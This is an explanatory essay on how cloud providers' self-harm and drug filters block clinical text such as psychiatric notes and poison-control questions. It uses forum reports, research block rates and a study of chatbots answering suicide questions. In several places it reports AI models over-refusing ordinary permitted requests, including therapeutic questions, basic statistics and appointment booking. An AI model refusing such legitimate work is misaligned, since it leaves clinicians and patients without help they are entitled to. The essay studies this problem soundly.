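# The clinical cost of generic self-harm and drug filters in health assistants

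## How content filters work and why clinical language sets them off

Many health assistants run on general-purpose language models, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some serve clinicians by turning dictation into notes, summarising records or answering questions about medicines. Others serve patients as symptom checkers, medication guides or therapy chatbots. The company that supplies the model usually also supplies safety measures designed for a general public that includes people who want to hurt themselves. Text about suicide, self-injury and drugs is therefore especially likely to trigger these measures.

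Text about self-harm and drugs is ordinary in health care. A safety measure there can block text that should have gone through, such as a psychiatrist's note or a question about a safe dose (over-blocking), or let through text it should have stopped, such as dangerous instructions to a person in crisis (under-blocking). Both errors can hurt patients, and with the same technology, reducing one usually increases the other.

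### Where a message can stop

A content filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of a language model and can block it. According to Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service, its own filter is a group of classifiers, or programs that sort text into categories. They check both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter blocks text graded at or above a severity threshold, which customers can adjust within limits.

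If the prompt reaches the threshold, the user gets no answer. The health application receives an HTTP 400 error, which means the server rejected the request, and the error names the category that set off the filter. If the model's answer reaches the threshold, the application usually gets an empty reply labeled "content_filter". If the application displays the answer piece by piece, the answer stops partway. The developer can show the doctor or patient an explanation, but if the developer didn't plan for the error, the user may see only a failure message or a blank field. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft's service completes the request unfiltered.

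A refusal comes from the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests. It declines in ordinary prose, typically with an apology and a suggestion to consult a professional. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal or, by some researchers, exaggerated safety. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, included a test for it in a health care benchmark covering 15 languages. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, also count answers that steer the conversation to a different topic as refusals. That seems right from the user's side, since someone who asks about a drug interaction and gets a paragraph on self-care still has no answer.

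The operator, meaning the company or hospital that runs the assistant, can also add a crisis script. When the assistant detects signs of danger, the user gets a fixed message with a helpline, an emergency number or advice to contact a clinician. The message can accompany an answer or replace it, and the difference matters clinically. *Helping patients stay safe from suicide*, from the RCGP, the professional body for British family doctors, advises doctors to give urgent-help details to everyone, including patients who do not need them that day. This is the fourth of its ten tips, after listening, asking directly about suicide and acting on immediate danger. A script that ends the conversation provides the contact details but leaves out the other steps.

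Developers can have trouble telling why a request was refused. Mujtaba (2026) complained in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, that an application used for booking medical appointments, among other things, kept receiving polite refusals. Its filters for violence and self-harm were already at their least restrictive ordinary setting. One volunteer blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot configure, while a Microsoft moderator suspected that the newer models were stricter. The refusals stopped after Mujtaba moved the application to another Azure region, and the volunteer then considered server load a plausible cause. Nobody in the thread established the cause, but the replies probably did not come from the adjustable filter, because it returns an error when it blocks a prompt.

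### Why clinicians need the words

Talk of suicide is routine in mental health care. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) screened video recordings of 319 outpatient visits in British mental health services and found exchanges about suicidal thoughts in 77, about one in four.

Clinicians who follow official guidance discuss suicide in detail. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* tells mental health practitioners to explore suicidal thoughts, intentions, plans and past behaviour, because people may deny them out of shame or fear. The Royal College of General Practitioners says family doctors should ask about past attempts, current plans, means and preparations, and record the details in the patient's notes. In the United States, Guideline Central's *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide*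 includes the availability of lethal means among the things to assess, though only as a weak recommendation. A safety plan, in which patient and clinician agree what to do in a crisis, also includes a step for putting lethal means out of reach. The words a self-harm filter is designed to catch therefore appear in the conversation, the clinical note and the plan the patient takes home.

Software that avoids the subject of suicide can miss information about it. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes a system that uses people's own writing to estimate how much support they need. Its shorter version was accurate overall but seemed to lose information about suicidality, and adding an explicit question on the subject improved it significantly. Some of that gain came about because the therapists whose judgements the system had to match had rated each person's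 need for support straight after assessing self-harm and suicidality. Still, clinicians would recognise the researchers' explanation that people often do not mention suicidal thoughts unless somebody asks.

People have long worried that asking someone about suicide plants the idea. Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, found this concern among ethics committees, researchers and clinicians, and it persists. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a study of cancer-care staff, one participant rejected this claim on a questionnaire but then told the interviewer that they worried about it.

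The evidence is against the worry that asking people about suicide harms them. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled thirteen articles on whether assessment itself causes harm and found no significant effect. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed seventeen studies and pooled eight that compared people who were asked such questions with people who were not. They found no significant difference in suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, either immediately or later, but called for more good randomised trials to settle the question. These findings undercut the idea that the words themselves are dangerous and that an assistant must therefore never raise the subject. They do not show what happens when a person in danger asks for information and gets it, because the studies tested only the effects of being asked questions.

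Poison services need a different set of details that would look suspicious in an open chat window, particularly a drug name next to a quantity and a body weight. According to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*, 55 American centres gave telephone guidance on nearly 2.1 million human exposures that year, and about two thirds of the cases needed only observation at home. To tell a harmless case from an emergency, the specialist has to know what the person took and how much. The list in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Calling the Poison Control Center* also includes the person's age and weight, and when and how it happened. HRSA, the US federal health agency behind the national Poison Help line, gives callers a similar list and adds that doctors and nurses often call the centres too. webPOISONCONTROL's *Help and FAQs* describes an automated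 online tool that takes the substance, amount, age, weight and time since exposure and usually gives a recommendation within three minutes.

Addiction care also involves detailed discussion of drug use. *Substance Use Harm Reduction in Medical Care* (Griffin, Whitley and colleagues, 2025), a guideline for New York State, recommends that clinicians ask patients about every substance they use and how they use it, and offer counselling on safer use. This is harm reduction, health advice that lowers the risks of drug use without requiring the person to stop first. The recommendations rest largely on emerging evidence and the committee's clinical experience, so they are open to dispute, but they are the guidance available to clinicians in the state. In Australia, the RACGP's *Prescribing drugs of dependence in general practice* (2015) advises family doctors to record the quantity, frequency, route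 and source of a patient's drugs.

In one of the New York examples, some people with HIV deliberately skip their antiretroviral medicine because they believe it interacts with alcohol or other drugs. Griffin and colleagues advise clinicians to review the possible interactions with the patient and, if none is significant, encourage them to keep taking the medicine even while drinking or using drugs. An assistant that declines to discuss recreational drugs leaves the false belief uncorrected.

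Microsoft's definitions treat self-harm terms as safe in a medical, educational or statistical context, and the filter lets safe text through. But personal experience of self-harm, including the search for professional help, counts as low severity, and wishes or fantasies about suicide count as medium. The line between these two levels is unclear because the definitions of both include personal experiences. A psychiatrist's note fits both the safe category and the more severe ones, because it is a medical document that reports a patient's wishes, plans and means, often in the patient's own words. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, reported that the filter kept blocking dictated psychology notes of this sort.

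A severity score rates the wording of a text but doesn't measure how likely anyone is to be harmed if the filter lets it through. In a hospital record, for example, the most serious sentence may be the one a colleague most needs to read.

### When blocking is the right choice

The probability of harm can be brought in with some simple decision theory. Suppose that the system can only answer or block. Let H be the cost of wrongly answering, when the use turns out to be harmful, and C the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless user. Right decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of harmful use, then answering costs p × H on average and blocking costs (1 − p) × C. Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

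p > C / (C + H)

If H is twenty times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that ratio, it makes sense to block a question even when about 95 of every 100 people who ask it mean no harm.

The filter's blocking threshold is a special case of a rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for classifiers whose two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Medicine has long had its own version of the rule. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), so a treatment with benefits nine times its harms is worth giving when that probability is over 10%. The filter's formula is the same, with blocking in place of treatment. When the researchers tested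 the idea on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, more of them chose to treat as the threshold fell, but a model that allowed for intuition and regret fitted their choices better than the formula alone.

Now take one question about the dangerous dose of a common medicine, in identical words, and put it to two services. All the figures here are invented. In a consumer chatbot, say, 5% of the people who ask it would use the answer to do harm. In a tool that admits only verified clinicians, the share is 0.1%. These shares are base rates. With C as the unit of cost and H at 20, consider a thousand askers in each place:

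- In the consumer service, 50 would do harm and 950 would not. Answering everyone costs 50 × 20 = 1,000, and blocking everyone costs 950. Blocking wins, narrowly.
- In the clinicians' tool, one would do harm and 999 would not. Answering everyone costs 20, and blocking everyone costs 999.

The consumer verdict flips if H is 18 times C instead of 20. The clinical verdict is much more robust, because blocking would break even only if wrongly answering were 999 times as bad as wrongly refusing.

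A real filter does better than a base rate alone because it uses the message's wording, but its output needs the same correction. Elkan derives a formula for converting a probability that is right for one population into the probability for another. If a filter correctly calibrated on the consumer service above gives a message a 50% chance of harmful use, the chance for the same message in the clinicians' tool is about 1.9%, well under the threshold. If the two kinds of error are weighted as before, the consumer service should block messages that score 4.8% or more, while the clinicians' tool should block only those whose consumer score passes about 72%.

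The conversion corrects only for the change in base rate, but harmless messages also differ between the two settings. Those from clinicians are full of overdoses, plans and means, so a high score is even weaker evidence of danger than the corrected figure suggests. *Your Provider's Safety Filter Is Product Policy You Can't Edit*, a blog post on TianPan.co, makes a similar argument from the developer's side: suppliers tune their filters to mixed traffic dominated by consumer chat, and the filter has no information about who is asking or what licence they hold. The post also cites OR-Bench, a test with 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. Models that refused more of the truly toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.878. Most models therefore became safer by lowering their threshold for refusal, rather than by getting better at distinguishing toxic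 prompts from harmless ones.

The formula omits several things. H varies with the question. An answer about a drug interaction can do less damage than one about a lethal quantity, and H can be very large, since deaths have followed chatbot advice. C is more than annoyance when the refused user is a parent whose child has just swallowed something. Blocking may also prevent less harm than H if the person can quickly find the same facts elsewhere. Besides answering fully or refusing, an assistant can use safe completion, which means giving the useful part of an answer and leaving out the dangerous detail.

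### A tool for patients is not a tool for clinicians

The 0.1% came from verifying clinicians, not from the word "medical", so the example does not support looser rules for everything medical.

A tool for patients may well serve people at higher risk than the public. Suicide risk is markedly elevated after a person has come to a health service with self-harm, as Roncete, Farhat and colleagues (2026) note in *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence*. A follow-up app might serve exactly these patients. If 10% of those who ask it about a dangerous dose would use the answer to harm themselves (again an invented figure), and each kind of error does as much harm as assumed earlier, the case for blocking is stronger for this app than for the consumer chatbot.

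The harm done by each kind of error also varies. When a patient writes that the thoughts have come back and asks what to do tonight, a block cuts off someone who has just done what guidelines encourage. If that makes a wrongful refusal five times as harmful as before, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 20%, and the same 10% now falls below it, which favors answering. So a patients' app might reasonably be stricter than a public chatbot about doses and more open about distress, which would require more than one self-harm setting.

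The operator also cannot simply let low-risk patients through. NHS England reports that 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, that five of them are in contact with mental health services, and that staff had rated four of those five as at low or no risk at their last contact. Suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. National guidance in England therefore tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. The guidance does not strictly apply to a filter, which grades sentences rather than people, but an app that uses the grade of one message to decide whether a patient gets any help comes uncomfortably close to the practice it rules out.

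Clinicians instead find out more, and one extra fact, such as age, can be informative. In poison centre figures for 2024, the intentional share of exposures rounds to 0.0% among children under six but is 60.2% among teenagers. Across all ages, 7.6% of intentional exposures ended in death or major effects, against 0.3% of unintentional ones. "Intentional" includes misuse as well as suicide attempts, and poison centre callers are not a sample of chatbot users. Even so, a question about swallowed tablets means something different if the person who swallowed them is two rather than sixteen. Poison specialists ask for the age, and an assistant could do the same before deciding whether to answer, though users can lie to it as easily as callers can lie on the phone.

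## Psychiatric records blocked by a cloud provider's filter

In November 2025, Müller's company began extending its transcription tool, which already worked well for doctors, to licensed psychologists and psychiatrists. The tool uses OpenAI's models on Azure, where the self-harm filter kept blocking the new users' notes. Some of the phrases Müller listed record past suicidal thoughts, but others record negative findings, such as suicidal thoughts "considered / denied" or no intention of self-injury. Clinicians have to write these down because the absence of suicidal thoughts is itself a finding, and whoever sees the patient next needs to know that somebody asked.

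The company had already loosened its filter settings as far as Microsoft allowed and had applied for an exemption from the self-harm category. Support staff told Müller that they had passed the request on, but the blocks continued, and Müller expected to have to change suppliers.

Elhanafy (2025), another developer, described similar trouble with a medical agent (a program in which the model can operate other software as well as write text) in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*. The agent was supposed to call a specific tool when a patient mentioned self-harm. With the self-harm filter set to its lowest level of blocking, some runs still ended as "incomplete", and in others the model ignored the instruction to call the tool. The filter was apparently stopping some of the messages that the agent was meant to catch. A month later, in *Handling Content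 Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, Elhanafy (2025) reported the same problem with a tool for writing up appointments as SOAP notes (a standard format that sets out the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan), and the only reply came from an AI system.

The oddest case comes from the forum post *Updates to content filtering?* (Donoher, 2025), about software that turned incident reports into structured data. Donoher suspected that the injuries described in the reports set off the self-harm filter. The filter blocked about 60% of runs that used the same report and instructions. Some weeks later it had stopped blocking the report, though Donoher had changed neither the prompt nor the settings. A volunteer on the forum replied that Microsoft can adjust its classifiers without announcing it and publishes no log of the changes. Donoher doesn't say what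 kind of organisation wrote the reports, so this may not be a health case. But it should worry anyone who tests a filter before launch, because a developer who tried that report once had about a 40% chance of seeing no problem.

These accounts all come from users posting on a public support forum. No independent party has checked their settings, and developers whose tools work have no reason to post, so we can't tell from the forum how common the problem is. But Microsoft's moderator accepted Müller's description and explained that the system often treats clinical phrases as high-risk because it cannot distinguish an assessment from an expression of intent.

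### How the filter grades a note

Microsoft now calls the system "guardrails" but has kept the same categories and severity levels. The self-harm category also covers eating disorders. When an application sends the model a psychiatrist's transcript, the service checks the latest message against the customer's threshold for prompts, then checks the finished note against a separate threshold for answers.

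The filter checks the patient's words twice, first in the prompt and then in the model's answer. A faithful summary repeats much of what the patient told the doctor, so if a developer loosens only the prompt threshold, the filter may still block the answer. With an agent, the operator can add two more checks, on what the model sends to a tool and on what the tool returns.

| Self-harm setting | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
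|---|---|---|
| Low | Text graded low, medium or high | Any customer |
| Medium (the default) | Text graded medium or high | Any customer |
| High | Text graded high | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing, but the service returns the grades | Approved customers |
| Off | Nothing | Approved customers |

The setting names are confusing, and Microsoft's June 2026 overview of the guardrails makes this worse by labelling Low the "least restrictive" setting and High the "most restrictive". The behaviour described in the same table is the reverse. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives the correct order. A clinic that relied on the overview's labels and chose Low to let more of its notes through would block more of them instead.

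The default setting can easily block a note that reports suicidal wishes, which Microsoft grades as medium. At High, the filter should block only text that seeks or gives methods, or that glorifies suicide or severe self-injury. A note that records in detail what a patient has been reading about might also be blocked at that setting. "Suicidal thoughts denied" is medical text and belongs in the safe grade, which no setting blocks. If Müller's settings were as loose as the post suggests, the classifier was misgrading the notes, and no threshold short of switching the filter off would have stopped it from blocking them.

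Misgrading may also depend on language. Microsoft trained and tested the text classifiers in eight languages (English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese) and warns that accuracy may vary in others. A hospital that writes its notes in Dutch or Polish has to test the classifiers' accuracy itself.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off. Only "managed customers", usually large accounts with their own Microsoft representatives, can apply for full control, and in December 2025 Microsoft wasn't accepting new managed customers. Microsoft's June 2026 instructions keep the restriction, so other customers can change the self-harm control but can't delete it.

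The forum replies were less clear than the documentation. The moderator told Müller that Microsoft doesn't support removing self-harm protection entirely on general-purpose services, but makes narrow exceptions for tightly controlled clinical ones. Applicants should expect to show verified clinician accounts, patient consent, audit logs, secure storage and a signed agreement on the handling of health data. Elhanafy, however, heard that nobody can fully disable the filters. After reading all of this, a small company could reasonably be unsure whether it was worth applying.

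### How much goes missing

Researchers who send psychiatric text through commercial services sometimes count the requests that get no response. The most detailed count is in *The Average Patient* (2026), a study from the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University that tested whether language models can imitate psychiatric patients. The researchers had 17 models fill in symptom questionnaires as patients with a stated severity of illness, and also conducted clinical interviews with seven of the models.

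In the main experiments, the cloud platform's self-harm filter blocked 75 of 27,785 prompts, or 0.27%. Of these, 68 came from one test, in which the researchers asked models to complete the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, as a mildly depressed person who had been warned that such forms contain checks for exaggeration. The filter blocked 13 or 14 of the test's 50 prompts for each of five OpenAI models, about 27% and a hundred times the average rate. The 50 prompts differed only in the order of the questions, which doesn't affect how dangerous they are. The filter blocked none of the PHQ-9 prompts about a severely depressed person.

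The filter blocked prompts for the EDE-Q, an eating-disorder questionnaire, much more often. It blocked between 53 and 58 of 450 prompts for each OpenAI model, or 12 to 13%. This time block rates were higher for more severe illness, at up to about 20% of prompts describing the two most severe levels. No prompts were blocked for the Gemini models, which the researchers accessed through Google's own platform.

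The interviews used a fixed script with one question about thoughts of death or self-harm. When Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, played a patient and had been told only how severe the depression was, the filter removed its answer to that question in 78.8% of interviews. When the researchers then tested some denials directly, the filter blocked all four that repeated the question's wording, which closely matches what Müller had reported from real dictation. *The Average Patient* therefore gives no result for suicidality in Llama's patients. The other six models that played patients lost no answers.

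Role-played patients and questionnaires are not hospital records, so these rates don't carry over directly. Studies of real records report anything from a handful of losses to a great many:

- Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, ran 200 emergency department notes through GPT-4 on Azure and got no usable response for three. They could have cut out the offending passages, but decided against it because those passages might matter for the question they were asking, and left the three notes out of the analysis.
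- *MedAlign* (2023), an early test of GPT-4 on questions about patients' health records, lost 44 of 303 questions to Azure's filter, nearly 15%. Self-harm was probably not the main cause. The researchers blamed descriptions of anatomy, and their example is a sentence about a baby who was having trouble breastfeeding.

Changing suppliers, as Müller was considering, may not be enough. *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which tests how well models detect mental health crises, gave 600 texts to several commercial models. Most labelled all of them, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 14, and the service logged the reason as prohibited content. Gemini had processed the eating-disorder questionnaires that Azure's filter blocked, yet it returned nothing for crisis texts that other companies' models could label. A hospital would have to test each service on the kind of notes the hospital keeps.

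### Why a low average can mislead

Whether a loss of 2% or 3% of records is minor depends on which records are lost.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes from 1,000 psychiatric patients, 40 of the patients have recently attempted suicide. If the filter blocks 20 of those 40 patients' notes and five of the other 960, it blocks 25 notes, or 2.5%, which is about the rate in *CRADLE Bench*. Of the 975 notes that remain, 20 record an attempt, so a researcher who works from them will report that 2.1% of patients recently attempted suicide, when the true figure is 4%.

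If the filter had blocked 2.5% of each group, it would have removed one note about an attempt and 24 others. That would have left 39 in 975, which is exactly 4%, and the researcher would have lost only a little precision. All of the bias comes from the difference between the two block rates, which readers can't see if a paper gives only the overall rate.

The same gap can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose 40 patients attempted suicide, but the filter blocks the notes of 20 of them. If the model correctly identifies 18 of the other 20, its sensitivity, the share of real cases it finds, appears to be 90%, but it found only 45% of all 40 patients. *CRADLE Bench* therefore scores Gemini both ways, once on the 586 texts with a valid output and once on all 600, with each blocked text counted as an error. Its main comparison uses the first, higher score.

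Researchers can calculate how far off their results could be. In the example, the true rate would be 20 in 1,000 (2.0%) if none of the 25 blocked notes recorded an attempt and 45 in 1,000 (4.5%) if all of them did, so it must lie somewhere in that range. The possible error is small for Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 found every patient with a history of incarceration among the notes it processed, and even if all three missing notes recorded such a history, counting them as misses would lower its sensitivity only to about 97%. When the range is too wide, a clinician can read the blocked notes, which would not take long for 25.

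Missing outputs changed the results of *The Average Patient*. The filter removed some of Llama's answers about symptoms other than suicidality, and the researchers excluded the nine affected interviews out of 80. Restoring those interviews raised the measured difference between patients with the same total score from 0.48–0.82 to 0.91–1.16, so the filter had made Llama's patients look more alike than they were. Some of the added difference could be guesswork, because the model that rated the transcripts had to infer the missing answers from the rest of the conversation.

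*IatroBench* (2026), a test of what models leave out of their medical answers, had an even bigger swing, though possibly not because of a filter. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 73 of 220 prompts framed as a physician's, and for none of the 220 matching prompts from laypeople. On a scenario about rationing insulin, nine of its ten replies to the physician were blank and the tenth was clinically excellent. In a smaller set of answers scored in detail, the difference between the two framings was −0.52 with the blanks counted and +0.41 without them, so counting the blanks changed which group seemed to get the better answers. The researchers did not record the reason the service gave for stopping, so they can't tell whether a filter removed the text or the model used up its allowance before writing anything visible.

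I chose my invented numbers to illustrate harm to the sickest patients, so they may make the extent of that harm look more certain than it is. The eating-disorder prompts fit the pattern, with more blocks at higher severity. The depression prompts don't, because the filter blocked the mild cases instead, and in *MedAlign* it apparently blocked text about anatomy. Still, a self-harm filter is built to detect talk of self-harm, and in real notes such talk tends to be about the patients in most danger. Nobody seems to have tested this by publishing block rates for real psychiatric notes by severity of illness. A hospital whose note-writing tool has been blocked already has the data to do so.

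The average does not help an individual patient if the one note out of 40 that fails to reach the discharge summary is the one about last night's overdose.

### Switching the filter off, or down

If only verified clinicians use a tool, base rates strongly favour letting their notes through. A developer can set the self-harm threshold to High for both prompts and answers the same day, without asking anyone. Müller and Elhanafy's work suggests that this may not be enough, and the next step requires approval that most small companies can't currently get.

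Annotation without blocking looks like the best fit for clinical work. The service grades the text and returns the category and severity, but the full note gets through, and the application can flag it for a clinician. Microsoft can also return grades for text that a customer's settings let through, so a developer who sets the threshold to High gets part of this benefit without approval, because text graded low or medium passes with its grade attached. However, as of June 2026, Microsoft's guardrails for agents can block text but can't annotate it without blocking. This is unfortunate for a tool like Elhanafy's, whose purpose was to detect self-harm and act on it.

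Approval for a clinicians' tool shouldn't extend to patients who use the same company's chatbot. A developer can keep the two separate by choosing a filter configuration for each request. A psychiatrist's dictation could be annotated but not blocked, while a patient's chat keeps a strict threshold for the model's answers and a looser one for the patient's messages. This would let patients describe a crisis without letting the model describe a method.

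### Sending the note to a person

When the filter blocks something, a person can take over. The moderator advised Müller to store the raw transcript securely and have a clinician review it before any of it goes to the language model. This is sensible record-keeping, but it doesn't prevent blocking, because the clinician's approval doesn't change the words and the approved note still has to pass through the same filter. The moderator also suggested sending only redacted text, but redaction would remove the sentences that clinicians should record under guidelines.

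The review is more useful after the block. Microsoft doesn't apply the filter to Whisper, its speech-to-text model, so the transcript should still be available when the summary is blocked. The application can then show the clinician the transcript, make clear that the automatic note is missing and let them write it. But it must first detect the failure. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises developers to check the reason the service gives for ending each answer. This check is essential for clinical notes because a note that the filter cut off halfway can look finished. The same check would have settled the question about the blank answers in *IatroBench*.

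Elhanafy got a variant of this advice, which was to have a separate classifier screen each message first and send anything that suggests self-harm directly to a tool that notifies support staff, bypassing the model. That avoids incomplete runs, but it depends entirely on the first classifier, and a general-purpose one may fail to distinguish assessment from intent, just as the filter does. Some companies build classifiers specifically for mental health. This setup also needs someone on duty to read the notifications.

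Under any such arrangement, clinicians end up writing their most difficult notes by hand and get help only with the easy ones. This makes the software less useful, but the arrangement is still far better than a blank field.

### Running the model inside the hospital

A hospital can also avoid the supplier's filter by running an open model on a system it controls. Researchers in Dresden and Oxford have done this with psychiatric notes. They did it mainly for privacy, but the notes are full of the language that Azure blocked for Müller.

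*Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models* (Wiest, Verhees and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in Dresden in which versions of Llama 2, installed on a hospital computer, classified 100 admission notes by whether they described a suicidal patient. Two psychiatrists had determined the correct answers. The best version detected 83.0% of the suicidal patients and correctly cleared 91.8% of the others. Results depended heavily on the prompt. With no worked examples, the same model found only 42.6% of suicidal patients, and asking it to reason before answering lowered the figure to 17.0%. Wiest and colleagues think that a sensitivity of 80% may be enough for research, but that a tool for detecting suicide risk in the clinic should come close to 100%, even if that means more false alarms.

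The Oxford study, *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026), is larger and uses a newer model, Google's open Gemma 3. The model was compressed to fit on a modest graphics card and ran inside the secure environment of an NHS mental health trust. It had to find notes that recorded an act of self-harm, as opposed to thoughts or a risk assessment, and identify when the act happened. On 268 test notes, it found about 91% of those that recorded self-harm, and about 92% of the notes it flagged were correct. It did worse on timing, finding only three quarters of the notes about self-harm in the previous 90 days, when the danger of another episode is greatest. An older and much smaller type of model, trained on the trust's own labelled notes, did slightly better on the simpler question of whether a note recorded recent self-harm.

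The machine in the Oxford study was a rented Azure server. Microsoft applies its filter to the models it sells, but not to models that customers install on its servers themselves. A hospital can therefore avoid the filter without having its own server room, as long as it controls the model.

In exchange, it has to do the testing itself. Kormilitzin and colleagues tested their model on notes chosen to include many cases of self-harm, and they warn that false alarms will make up a larger share of the flags in routine use. Suppose 2% of ordinary notes record self-harm and the model performs as it did in the test, where it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other notes. Out of 10,000 notes, it would correctly flag about 182 and wrongly flag about 294, so about 38% of its flags would be right. The team also found that the model mistook stock phrases in risk-assessment templates for real events and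 missed self-harm mentioned briefly in a long account of the patient's life.

When a model overlooks a mention of self-harm, the summary has the same gap as if the note had been blocked, but there is no error message. The two studies also tested only whether a model can find self-harm in a record, which is easier than writing the record, and an open model can still decline a request because of its own training. I still expect many psychiatric services to run open models on their own systems if approvals stay as hard to get as they are now. A model on the hospital's own system also stays the same until the hospital changes it, so a note that passed in testing should still pass later.

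## Suicide questions and crisis alerts tested against clinicians' judgement

Blocking a psychiatrist's note is clearly a mistake. The right response is less clear when a chatbot gets a question about suicide from an unknown person, who could be a student, a worried parent or someone planning an attempt. Several research groups have measured how closely chatbots' responses match clinicians' judgement.

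### Thirty questions, asked 9,000 times

In August 2025, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study led by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation. According to Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, the researchers wrote 30 questions, some about policy and statistics, some about the process of a suicide attempt and some asking for therapeutic guidance. Thirteen clinicians, including psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The researchers used the average ratings to sort the questions into five risk levels.

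The researchers then put every question to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 100 times each. Two members of the team coded all 9,000 replies. A reply counted as direct if it answered the question with specific information, and as indirect if it deflected, generalised or refused.

| Clinicians' rating of the question | ChatGPT, direct answers | Claude, direct answers | Gemini, direct answers |
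|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| High risk | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Very high risk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The very-high-risk questions asked for instructions, and all three chatbots declined them every time. ChatGPT and Claude answered most of the questions that clinicians rated one level lower, as high-risk. ChatGPT answered 73% of the low-risk questions, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, which was slightly lower than its rate for high-risk questions.

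The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. HealthDay reported that the odds of a direct answer at the low, medium and high levels did not differ significantly from the odds at the very low level. The small number of questions may be part of the reason. Thirty questions across five levels is an average of six per level, and asking the same question 100 times does not add new questions. In a group of six, the rate changes by about 17 percentage points if a chatbot always answers one of the questions instead of never answering it.

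### Requests for help in the middle of the scale

ChatGPT's odd results at the middle risk levels come partly from the type of question. It tended not to answer therapeutic questions directly, even low-risk ones such as a request for good online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet both ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions that compared the lethality of methods. In the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain said that ChatGPT answered one such question, rated high-risk, every time.

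A model could easily produce this seemingly backwards pattern if it reacts to signs of distress in the wording. A question about lethality can be phrased as a request for a statistic, with no mention of the person asking, while a request for resources mentions suicidal thoughts and sounds like a crisis. The model would then be most cautious with the people who ask for help. The study didn't test this explanation, though the researchers warned that a chatbot might refuse because of a keyword rather than an understanding of the context.

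The clinicians rated how much an answer could help someone harm themselves, not how much danger the person asking was in. A request for a list of support services gets a low rating even if the person is desperate, because the list is of no use for self-harm. The ratings are therefore a good guide to which information to withhold, but they don't reliably identify who needs a crisis referral.

McBain's example of a medium-risk question is a person who says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. He wants the chatbot to acknowledge how hard this is, suggest a mental health expert and give a helpline number. He doesn't want it to show an error code or say that it can't discuss suicide. The study could well have coded McBain's preferred reply as indirect, since it is mostly a referral. A low rate of direct answers to medium-risk questions may therefore be good or bad, depending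 on what the chatbots wrote instead.

The chatbots usually responded instead with a generic message encouraging the person to talk to a friend or a professional, or to call a helpline. The researchers recorded whether a reply included these suggestions but, as Fortune (2025) noted, didn't rate the reply's quality. ChatGPT consistently gave an old helpline number instead of 988, the current number of the American Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

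Gemini was cautious even about basic statistics, and McBain thought Google might have "gone overboard". He was also less strict about high-risk questions than the headlines suggested. In the Gazette interview he suggested that chatbots might answer adults' questions up to the high-risk level and young people's only up to medium, and refuse to answer very-high-risk questions from anyone. Under that rule, ChatGPT's 78% would be acceptable for adults, although the published study had called the answers about lethality a particular concern. McBain cared more that experts should agree on the rule through some recognised process. He also suggested treating a run of questions as a separate kind of trigger, because someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks about methods has revealed more than any single message does.

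The panel was a small convenience sample of thirteen clinicians, so another panel might have judged the questions differently. The study also asked standardised questions one at a time, so it couldn't test McBain's point about a series of questions.

### Whether cloud filters affected the answers

In October 2024 the researchers queried the models through cloud platforms instead of the chatbots' public apps. They used Microsoft's Azure for GPT-4o mini, which represented ChatGPT in the study, Amazon Bedrock for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google Vertex for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Azure's self-harm filter is the one that blocked Müller's psychiatric notes, so some of the refusals could in principle have come from the cloud platform instead of the model. The press accounts of the study don't mention the filter settings.

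The form of the refusals suggests that filters played a small part. A block by Azure's filter would have produced an error or an empty reply, but Petrova reports that the chatbots typically wrote a generic referral. In 404 Media's example of an indirect reply to a question about statistics, the chatbot apologizes and declines in full sentences, which is over-refusal by the model.

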